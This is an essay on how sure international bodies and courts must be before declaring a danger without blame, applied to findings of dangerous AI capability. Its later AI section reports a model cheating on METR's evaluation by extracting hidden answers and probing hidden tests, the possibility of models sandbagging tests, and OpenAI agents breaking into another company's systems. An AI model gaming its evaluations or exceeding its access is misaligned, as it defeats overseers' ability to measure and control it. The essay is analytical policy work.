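- Since 2019 Iran had failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, which was non-compliance.
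- The agency was unable to verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons.
- The Director General's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

The accusation concerned old sites where inspectors had found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. The inspectors linked the sites to a secret programme that had run until the early 2000s, but they could not tell whether the missing material had been used up, had been mixed with declared material or was still hidden. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, and postponed the formal report to the Security Council.

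Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The timing does not show that the vote caused the attack, because a campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, and UN Geneva's account of the vote mentions talk of an impending Israeli strike. The finding may have made the strikes easier to justify, but that is hard to test.

Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. The Security Council's six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force that autumn, as the British ambassador Kitsell (2025) told the Board in November. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June 2026 the Board demanded full information about Iran's enriched uranium, with 21 votes in favour, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*. In September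 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any measure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

In a report of 13 November the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran can say how much is left. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي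 يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). On 19 November four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

The agency can therefore refuse to vouch for a programme for reasons outside the state's control, and its statement need not blame anyone. In Iran's case, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation, but it still blamed its lack of knowledge on Iran's lack of cooperation.

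### A threat to the peace

The Security Council can act without finding that anyone has broken the law. Once it determines under Article 39 of the United Nations Charter that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", it can order sanctions or authorise force. A threat to the peace may be a lawful activity, a civil war or an event that nobody intended. The appeal judges of the ICTY, the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, wrote in 1995 that a threat to the peace is a more political concept than aggression.

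The UN Charter sets no standard of proof for these Security Council decisions. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. A state's best protection against a mistaken finding is therefore a permanent member willing to veto it, but that member can block a correct finding just as easily.

In July 2006 the Council ordered something close to a halt when it made Iran's suspension of enrichment compulsory. The IAEA's Board had described the suspension in 2005 as voluntary and not legally binding. In December 2006 the Council imposed sanctions because Iran had not complied. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban enrichment for peaceful purposes, and the Council did not have to decide that Iran was making a bomb. But the order followed an earlier finding of non-compliance, so it is not a clean example of burdening a state without blaming it.

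Two other decisions are clearer examples. In 2004 the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace, and required every state to pass laws to keep these weapons from terrorists. In September 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. No government was at fault. The Council used the finding to request aid for the affected countries and to urge others to lift their travel restrictions, which shows that such a finding can bring a state help as well as losses.

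### Health emergencies

The World Health Organization (WHO) had declared the same Ebola outbreak a "public health emergency of international concern" a month earlier. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that covers nearly every state, this is an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

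The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event qualifies. He has to consider information from the affected state, the advice of an expert committee, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, further spread and disruption to international traffic. None of these factors concerns fault. Since September 2025 he can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a more serious category that also involves no finding of fault.

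Because the criteria concern risk, a declaration can be justified even if the disease never spreads. The regulations do not say how sure the Director-General must be, and he can overrule his experts. In July 2022 he declared mpox an emergency although nine of them opposed it and only six were in favour.

The experts are sometimes more cautious about recommending an emergency declaration because it could harm the affected country. They declined three times to recommend one for the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018. In June 2019, after the disease had reached Uganda, the committee's acting chairman said a declaration would bring little benefit and might provoke travel and trade restrictions that would hurt Congo. The committee recommended a declaration in July.

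This is close to a pure case of the burden rationale, since nobody was accusing Congo of anything. The outbreak was well documented, so the experts did not really want more proof. They doubted that announcing an emergency was worth the harm. Critics objected that the committee's job was to say whether an emergency existed, not whether announcing it was wise. The regulations only partly support the critics, because they list disruption to traffic among the things to consider.

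### The Omicron travel bans

On 25 November 2021 scientists in South Africa announced a new variant of the virus that causes Covid-19. Laboratories in Botswana had detected it too. The WHO named it Omicron the next day and classed it as a "variant of concern". It did not declare a new emergency, because the Covid-19 emergency it had declared in January 2020 was still in force.

Britain announced the same evening that it would stop flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. European Union members agreed to suspend travel from seven countries in southern Africa, and the United States barred most travellers from eight. Several of these countries had not yet reported any cases. The WHO had advised governments not to rush into such bans.

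South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in detecting new variants. The travel bans hurt a tourist industry that was counting on the southern summer, and scientists warned that with so few flights they might run out of the chemicals they needed to track the virus. Dutch health authorities soon found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before the South African announcement, but the Netherlands did not face comparable bans. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when Omicron was already spreading fast in both countries.

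The governments that imposed the bans knew very little about how dangerous the variant was. They wanted more time, and a short precaution on weak evidence can be reasonable, as it was for the interim orders on nuclear tests and tuna. But the threshold formula assumes that the decision-maker takes the burden on the other side into account. Most of the burden of Britain's ban fell on southern Africa, so Britain had an incentive to act on weaker evidence than the formula would recommend. The International Health Regulations are supposed to correct for this by requiring that such measures rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than necessary, but the WHO cannot enforce these requirements.

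No one had accused South Africa or Botswana of causing the variant, but a disease can stigmatise a country without an accusation. Six months earlier, the WHO had begun naming variants after Greek letters, partly to stop people naming them after the places that reported them.

### Do costs without blame deter disclosure?

A government that expects to suffer for reporting a danger has a reason to keep quiet. A plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat in 1994 killed fewer than 60 people, yet estimates of India's losses from cancelled travel and trade run to nearly two billion dollars. Other governments will have noticed those losses. The first cases of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. Fear of economic loss is one plausible motive, but the Chinese authorities also had political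 reasons for secrecy, and governments seldom record why they conceal something.

Iran's case also suggests that findings can make states less open. After the 2025 finding, Iran reportedly announced a new enrichment plant. When the Board passed another resolution that November, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) attributes the cancellation to the resolution. But the Board had accused Iran, and two countries had bombed it, so the case is weak evidence about the harm a finding does when it assigns no blame.

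South Africa itself is good evidence against the claim that travel bans deter governments from reporting new variants. It announced an earlier variant in December 2020, and Britain and other countries promptly banned flights. Less than a year later, it still reported Omicron within days of identifying it. In 2022, after the second round of bans, its scientists reported two more Omicron lineages. This evidence is limited, though, because South Africa is only one country, it has independent scientists, and a government that was deterred from reporting would not show up in the evidence.

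South Korea's disclosure suggests that the chance of discovery matters as well. It confessed to the enrichment experiments only when it was about to face stricter inspections. A simple calculation shows why. Let *C* be the cost to a state once a danger becomes known, *P* the extra penalty for having hidden it, and *q* the chance that someone finds out. Disclosure costs *C*, and concealment costs *q* × (*C* + *P*) on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

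*q* > *C* / (*C* + *P*)

If *C* and *P* are both 10, a government loses less by disclosing only if the chance of discovery is above one in two. If aid or shorter restrictions reduce *C* to 2, the chance only has to be above one in six. If there is no penalty for concealment, a government always loses less by hiding the danger, unless discovery is certain. The calculation leaves out a government's concern for its own people, who may need the warning most. It also assumes that silence protects the country, but silence did not protect those of South Africa's neighbours that had reported no cases.

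On this reasoning, a system that never blames anyone could discourage disclosure. A better system would announce dangers without blame and condemn only those who hide them. The IAEA's Board gave roughly this justification for treating South Korea more gently than Iran. A higher standard of proof would be much less help to an honest government, or to an AI developer that reports a dangerous capability, because whoever discloses a danger usually supplies the proof.

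## Confining or deporting people as dangerous: proof without blame in national law

International bodies that announce a danger seldom say how sure they must be before doing so. National courts have had to decide how much proof to require, because governments sometimes want to confine or deport people who are dangerous but not guilty of anything, and those people can lose almost as much as convicted criminals.

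### Addington v. Texas

In December 1975 Texas police arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital, where he had been many times before. At a six-day trial, two psychiatrists testified that he had schizophrenia and was probably dangerous to himself and others. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The judge told the jury to base its decision on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and it decided against him. Addington argued that Texas should have had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The state's highest court ruled that Texas only had to show that its case was more likely true than not.

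In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence to confine someone as mentally ill and dangerous. It explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. In a dispute about money they share that risk roughly equally, but an individual should not have to do so when a mistake would hurt him much more than the state. The Court was concerned about both the loss of liberty and the "adverse social consequences" of being found mentally ill and dangerous. It considered whether to call those consequences stigma less important than recognising how much harm they could do.

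Stigma can therefore come from a finding that involves no blame. Addington's neighbours and employers might shun him even though no court had said he did anything wrong. In the threshold formula, removing the blame from a finding reduces *S*, but not always to zero.

The opinion leaves open whether lost liberty would have been enough without the stigma. But in *Jones v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court let the government indefinitely confine a defendant acquitted on grounds of insanity, on ordinary civil proof that he was insane. He lost the same liberty as Addington, so that loss does not always require heightened proof. The justices pointed out that the government had already proved beyond reasonable doubt that such a defendant committed a criminal act, which indicates that he is dangerous. That earlier finding reduces how much new evidence is needed to meet the standard, but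 it doesn't justify lowering the standard. A better reason for lowering it may be that a man publicly known to have committed the act has less reputation left to lose.

### Why not criminal-level proof?

The justices refused Addington the criminal standard he wanted. They reasoned that commitment is not punishment, and that doctors and relatives who keep watching a patient can correct a mistake. They also thought that freeing a seriously ill person harms him, because he goes untreated and still faces stigma. These reasons fit the formula because they imply that a wrongful commitment is less harmful than a wrongful conviction, or that a missed commitment is more harmful than a mistaken acquittal.

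The Court's remaining reason was that, because psychiatry is so uncertain, a state might never be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. But how hard something is to prove has no bearing on how bad a mistake would be. If the right threshold were 0.95 and psychiatrists could never get past 0.80, the formula would imply that nobody should be committed. *Clear but Unconvincing*, a law review article, argues that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left the unreliability of psychiatric opinion to experts and the legislature.

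The justices replied in advance that even the criminal standard is a compromise between protecting the accused and what can be proved. That is a fair answer if some people ought to be committed on uncertain evidence, but whether they ought to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The difficulty of proof therefore supports the justices' conclusion less than it seems to.

Predicting violence is also harder than the opinion suggests. In a letter to a psychiatric journal in the early 2000s, the psychiatrist Szmukler estimated that a realistic test for serious violence would correctly identify 52 per cent of the patients who become violent and 68 per cent of those who do not. If one patient in ten will become violent, only about 15 per cent of those who test positive will become violent. Even if the test were right 90 per cent of the time for both groups, which he called "wildly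 unrealistic", the figure would be only 50 per cent.

On figures like these, Texas could not have shown by clear and convincing evidence that Addington *would* hurt someone, though it could perhaps have shown that he belonged to a group in which 15 per cent do. The standard the justices chose is workable only if "dangerous" means posing a substantial risk. Even if a court is very sure that a risk is 15 per cent, it still has to decide whether that is enough to lock someone up, and more evidence will not settle that question.

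### Rehman: assessing a danger to national security

Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion working in Oldham, applied in 1997 to stay in Britain permanently. The Home Secretary refused and decided to deport him because of alleged links to an Islamic terrorist organisation. The Security Service thought Rehman unlikely to commit violence in Britain but believed he was recruiting and raising money for fighters abroad. He appealed to a special tribunal that could hear secret evidence. The tribunal considered the main allegations one at a time, found none proved to "a high civil balance of probabilities", and allowed his appeal.

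In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously sent the case back to the tribunal. Lord Hoffmann wrote that a standard of proof makes sense for deciding whether an event happened, but is "not particularly helpful" for judging how much future danger there is. The Home Secretary had to weigh the probability of harm to national security, the importance of the interest at stake, and the serious consequences of deportation for Rehman. These are roughly the quantities in the threshold formula, but the minister weighs them together in each case and has no fixed threshold to meet.

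Lord Slynn said that if the government relied on specific past acts, fairness still required it to prove them to the civil standard. Lord Hoffmann added that the tribunal could reject the Home Secretary's opinion if it had no factual basis in the evidence. The government therefore had to prove any claim that Rehman had raised money for fighters in Kashmir, but whether a man who did so endangered Britain was a matter for assessment.

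The boundary is less clear than that suggests, because the Home Secretary could also take into account information that he could not prove. The judges agreed that the case as a whole might show a danger even if no single act could be proved "to a high degree of probability". Suppose there are four independent allegations, each 40 per cent likely to be true. A tribunal that considers them one by one will reject all four, although the chance that at least one is true is 87 per cent. But if all four came from the same informer, that chance may be no higher than 40 per cent. When the evidence is secret, the person facing deportation will find it hard to show that the allegations share a source.

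The judges took into account the harm that deportation would do to Rehman, who had a wife and two children born in Britain. They did not mention the stigma of being called a supporter of terrorism, which must have been considerable. In the United States, by contrast, the government has had to justify deportations with "clear, unequivocal, and convincing" evidence. The US Supreme Court explained in Addington's case that the consequences of deportation were drastic and that the issues were basically factual, so the government could prove them objectively. Similar harm to the person deported therefore led to strict proof where the dispute was about facts, but to no fixed standard where it was about future danger.

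Lord Hoffmann also thought that judges should defer to the Home Secretary, who had access to intelligence and answered to voters. He wrote his opinion before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and added in a postscript that they showed how serious the consequences of failure can be. These reasons support letting a minister decide, but they do not show that weaker evidence is enough. An international body could match the minister's expertise more easily than his accountability to voters.

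### Re B: serious allegations and ordinary proof

English child protection law separates proof from prediction more clearly. A court may take a child into care only if the child is suffering significant harm or is likely to. In 1996 the House of Lords held that "likely" here means a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, given how grave the feared harm is. But the facts on which the prediction rests must be more likely than not to be true. The UK Supreme Court said in *Re S-B (Children)* (2009) that a smaller chance of harm justifies immediate action when the fear is that a child will be killed than when it is that the child will not be sent to school.

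In *Re B* (2008), a sixteen-year-old girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the trial judge could not decide which of them was telling the truth. The children's guardian asked the House of Lords to accept a "real possibility" of past abuse as a basis for protecting the younger children. The judges unanimously refused. Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system in which "the only values are 0 and 1", so a court must treat an unproved fact as not having happened. Baroness Hale pointed out that otherwise the accused man would have to prove his innocence. The nuclear safeguards agreements place a similar burden on states.

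Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reports that Baroness Hale also wanted to announce "loud and clear" that the standard was the simple balance of probabilities. In her view, neither the seriousness of the allegation nor that of the consequences should change it. That rules out both the stigma and burden rationales in these cases, even though a finding of child abuse is among the most shaming a civil court can make.

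She also rejected any automatic link between the seriousness of an allegation and its improbability. In passages quoted in *The civil standard of proof confirmed* (Code, 2008), she agreed that murder is usually improbable, but not when there is a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby. Drug abuse is serious and all too common. An animal in Regent's Park is more likely to be a dog than a lion, unless it is seen next to the zoo's lion enclosure and the door is open. Once doctors have established that somebody broke a baby's bones, it makes no sense to argue that each of the two people who could have done it is unlikely to have hurt a baby.

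The consequences can be serious even though they do not affect the standard of proof. Baroness Hale returned to the subject in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013), where she wrote that it is serious for the state to take a child from its family, and also serious to leave a child to be ill-treated. If the two mistakes are about equally bad, ordinary proof is enough, as in the border disputes.

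Heightened proof survived *Re B* in some English civil cases. Lord Hoffmann set apart cases that are civil in form but have such serious consequences that courts apply the criminal standard or something like it, including orders against sex offenders and antisocial behaviour. In another case decided the same day, the House of Lords called the civil standard "finite and unvarying" but said that some contexts require a court to look at the facts more critically or more anxiously, according to LCCSA's *In the Matter of D (2008)*. A judge who looks anxiously enough at a shaming allegation may in effect demand stronger proof without admitting it.

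Canada's highest court followed *Re B* within months, in a case about sexual assault at a residential school for Indigenous children. York University's *Only One Civil Standard of Proof* (2008) notes that such allegations carry more stigma than other civil disputes, and that courts in both countries had often asked for stronger evidence because of it. Code welcomes the single standard but objects that judges may still consider "inherent" probabilities. He fears that a judge will think it inherently improbable that a clergyman would assault a child, and so treat prejudice as common sense. The danger is real, but judges cannot avoid having some view of what is probable, and it is safer for them to state it so that the parties can challenge it.

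Stratton (2019), writing about Australian law, agrees that courts are wrong to assume that serious allegations are unlikely, but thinks the standard should vary because a fixed one cannot deal properly with consequences that are improbable and grave. *Re S-B* illustrates his concern. One of two parents had bruised a four-week-old baby, and the trial judge put the likelihood that it was the father at 60 per cent. That left a substantial chance that it was the mother, who then had another son. The Supreme Court held that this chance could not count as a reason to fear for the second boy, though many people would want to know about it before leaving him with her. In the 2013 case, the trial judge acknowledged that the rule caused "consternation" among those who work to protect children.

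The rule throws away information about risk in order to protect families from intervention based on suspicion. Psychiatric commitment and deportation strike the balance differently:

| Decision | Facts about the past or present | Future danger |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric commitment in the United States | Clear and convincing evidence | Clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous |
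| Deportation from Britain for national security | More likely than not, for specific acts the government relies on | A real possibility of harm, weighed against the consequences for the person |
| Taking a child into care in England | More likely than not | A real possibility, which can be smaller if the feared harm is graver |

### How far states resemble people

Addington's best argument for stronger proof was that Texas would lock him up. A state cannot be locked up and has no private dignity to lose. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, rejects two attempts to play down the wrong done to harmless people mistakenly restrained as a preventive measure. Much of what makes that wrong serious is personal, so a government does not suffer it when it has to close a laboratory.

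The people who live in the state do bear the loss, though, and may lose jobs, income or protection from an enemy. These losses are usually spread widely. An order that costs a country of 50 million people $10 billion costs each of them $200 on average, and none of them loses what Addington lost. If the total loss is what matters, the burden rationale applies to states almost unchanged. It is much weaker if the worst loss to any one person matters most, except where an order ruins people or leaves them open to attack.

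Addington was also one person against a whole community, and the Court thought a mistake could injure him far more than it could injure Texas. A mistake about a state's programme could harm whole populations on either side, since other countries may suffer if nobody stops a dangerous one. Whether one side has much more to lose depends on the case, and the balance may be closer to that in child protection, where a mistake in either direction is serious.

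States can also usually defend themselves better than individuals can. A government can open its laboratories and send its own scientists to argue with the inspectors, while a parent often cannot disprove a suspicion of abuse. A small state accused on the basis of another country's secret intelligence is in a weaker position, similar to Rehman's.

Finally, the Court accepted less than criminal proof partly because doctors would go on reviewing Addington's condition. An international body could review an order against a state just as regularly. But lifting the order might not restore the state's position in the way that release restores a patient's liberty, because rivals may have overtaken the state while its programme was halted.

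## What a finding of dangerous AI capability would say

No international body has yet ordered a state to halt AI training, so any estimate of the stigma such an order would bring is partly guesswork. Much would depend on whether the order rested on a finding that a government had broken a rule or only on a finding that an AI system has a dangerous capability.

### Four findings

A body with the power to order a halt, meaning a binding order to stop specified training, might make any of four findings.

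| Finding | What the body must establish | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A model has a listed capability | What the model can do, measured against a written definition | Capability finding |
| A planned training run is likely to produce one | A forecast based on the size of the run, its methods and earlier models | Capability finding |
| A state hid or misreported training | What training took place, what the state had to declare and what it did declare | Wrongdoing finding |
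| A state continued after a halt | What the order covered, what training took place and the state's part in it | Wrongdoing finding |

A laboratory can build a dangerous model without breaking any law, so a finding that it has built one is not an accusation against anyone. A forecast about a planned training run is even further from an accusation, because the run has not happened yet. Such a forecast resembles the assessment of future danger in Rehman's deportation case.

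Concealing a training run is wrongdoing only if the state had a duty to report it. Even then, a wrong declaration may be an honest mistake, which is a breach but not a very shameful one. Continuing after a halt is harder to excuse, because the state itself was ordered to stop. But a company might go on training without its government's knowledge, and the charge against the state would then be closer to Serbia's failure to prevent genocide than to committing genocide.

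One test result could support both a finding that a model is dangerously capable and a finding that a government misreported its training. Suppose a government declares only small training runs, and inspectors then find a model that seems far too capable to have come from them. The model's capability becomes evidence of misreporting, much as uranium particles at undeclared sites became evidence against Iran. But the developers may have found a more efficient training method or copied someone else's model. A body may therefore be sure of the capability but quite unsure of the concealment, and should decide the two separately.

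### How OpenAI rated Astra

The nearest thing to a capability finding so far comes from a company judging its own product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. Its top level is "Critical". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two tests:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.
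- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on that version, remarked that the Critical cyber threshold "sounds extremely high".

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the company's next steps, including tighter security, monitoring of every use in which Astra could act on its own, and a pause in work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI therefore acted while still uncertain, as the nuclear safeguards agreements allow the IAEA's Board to do. But OpenAI accepted the burden itself, while an international body would impose it on someone else.

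By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence, and it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but at first let only a small group of testers use the most advanced cyber functions. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity. The finding therefore burdened customers as well as the company, but it did not keep the model off the market.

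The best evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes from long attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts supervised the attacks for safety but could not give Astra any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build an attack that broke out of a web browser's protections. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the public version. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

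The standard benchmarks are less convincing. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI suspected that the model had partly memorised the answers, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

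Irregular, an outside security firm, obtained a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This complicates the finding, because both tests for Critical refer to hardened systems. The two sets of testers, however, used different targets and may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". The first test, unlike the second, also requires success against "many" systems, and the system card describes only two of the expert-led successes in detail. A state could use these points to contest a finding like this one, though the browser attack is hard to dismiss.

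OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "believe" without giving a probability for either. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review such determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

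Since October, OpenAI has given a second model the same rating. It released this model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified the flaws as high severity and began releasing fixes, so the evidence does not come from OpenAI alone.

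The definition of Critical may change too. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because models were reaching levels that had been hypothetical when it wrote most of the text. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). That would move the assessment from the finished model to training, which is also where a halt would apply.

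### The European presumption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets a regulator act without testing a model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). The European Commission, the Union's executive, can change that figure as the technology changes.

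Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If the arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the presumption of systemic risk stands. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation than the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. That model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

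The regulator therefore has to establish only how much computation the training used, and the provider has to address any doubt about whether the model is dangerous. The Act does not say how probable it must be that the model is harmless. Relying on computation suits forecasts well, because a company knows roughly how much a training run will need before it starts, when there is no model yet to test.

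However, the presumption is a weak precedent for a halt because it burdens the provider much less. A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but can continue to train and sell it. A mistaken halt could deprive a country of a whole programme, while a provider whose model is wrongly classified wastes money on compliance.

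The Act also separates danger from blame. A company may lawfully cross the threshold but commits a breach if it fails to notify the Commission. Companies can treat the classification as a routine compliance matter. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its safety practices fit several new legal requirements, including the code of practice under the Act.

Computation is only a rough guide to capability, because better methods can produce a stronger model with the same amount of computation. OpenAI's leaders have proposed basing shared capability limits on other tests and on "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first limit would focus on whether people can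 still monitor what a model is doing.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Computation is probably easier to check, because inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity it requires.

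### One model, three time horizons

Even when a body can test a model, the result may depend heavily on how it scores the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains is the time a human would need for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts, not how long the AI can keep running.

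METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, but the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

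The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts. Suppose a treaty banned models with a horizon above 50 hours:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95 per cent interval | Above a 50-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unclear |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range | Apparently yes |

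A higher standard of proof would not resolve this, because a judge who insisted on being 95 per cent sure would still have to decide which row to use. When the International Court of Justice asked whether Belgrade knew of the plan to kill the men of Srebrenica, there was a true answer, even if the evidence did not reveal it. Here the testers had the record of what the model did, and the remaining question was what should count as being able to do a task. Judges in genocide cases also face disputes about definitions, such as what it means to "destroy" a group, but they are interpreting a treaty from 1948. A body testing AI might have to settle its scoring rules while the developer waits for the result.

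The right rule probably depends on the danger. If the worry is that a model can do weeks of honest research by itself, stealing the answers shows very little. If the worry is that it can break into computer systems, extracting hidden code is a small example of that. OpenAI's cyber benchmarks differ on a similar point. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that to take control of the program. ExploitGym gives no credit for succeeding through a different flaw.

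Refusals cause the same problem. On a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra scored 63 per cent, or 90 per cent if refusals counted as correct. OpenAI's warning level was the experts' score of 80 per cent. OpenAI relied on the 90 per cent figure, which makes sense as a precaution because someone might find a way around the refusals. That figure would be harder to defend as proof that the model knew the answers.

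METR considered none of its three estimates robust but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend resembles the improbability rationale, since a sudden leap would be surprising and so would need more evidence. This reasoning is sensible, but it would miss a real leap.

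METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of its report. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other outside assessors much deeper access, including to source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An international body would need access at least as good from governments, which have more to hide than OpenAI does.

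Success on these tests is also much stronger evidence than failure. When a model breaks into the public version of a browser, other experts can repeat the attack to check that it works, which is better proof than most courts get. But OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because better prompts, more time or further training might bring out abilities that its tests missed. A model that succeeds at a task once in 50 attempts will fail ten times in a row about 82 per cent of the time. A model might also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI thinks it probably could not reliably detect this in Astra.

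A body could sometimes be nearly certain that a model is dangerous, but hardly ever that it is safe. It could also reduce its doubts by testing the model again, whereas a court judging a massacre cannot repeat the event. Retesting makes a demanding standard easier to meet for a finished model. It does not help with a planned training run, because there is no model to test yet and waiting for better evidence means letting the training go ahead.

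### The argument that nobody is blamed

A finding of dangerous capability would differ from a finding of genocide or forgery in several ways. It would be true no matter who built the model or why. It requires no evidence of intent, and the capability may have surprised the people who trained the model. The capability may also be useful, as the Firefox repairs show.

Companies also announce these findings about themselves, which states accused of grave wrongs rarely do. In ITPro's account of California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the company for what its models did and how it ran its business, not for having built a model that can find security flaws. ITPro quotes him alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and speed before safety. In one of those incidents, OpenAI's agents had broken into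 the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

This suggests that people can tell a capability from misconduct, but it is inferred from only one company's experience. Nobody knows how the public would react if an international body made such a finding about a state. The press reported careful rulings on Myanmar and Eritrea as verdicts of guilt.

### Implied recklessness

People who hear that a government's laboratories have built something dangerous may wonder why the government allowed it, which the finding doesn't explain. How strongly the finding suggests recklessness should depend on what else the public knows.

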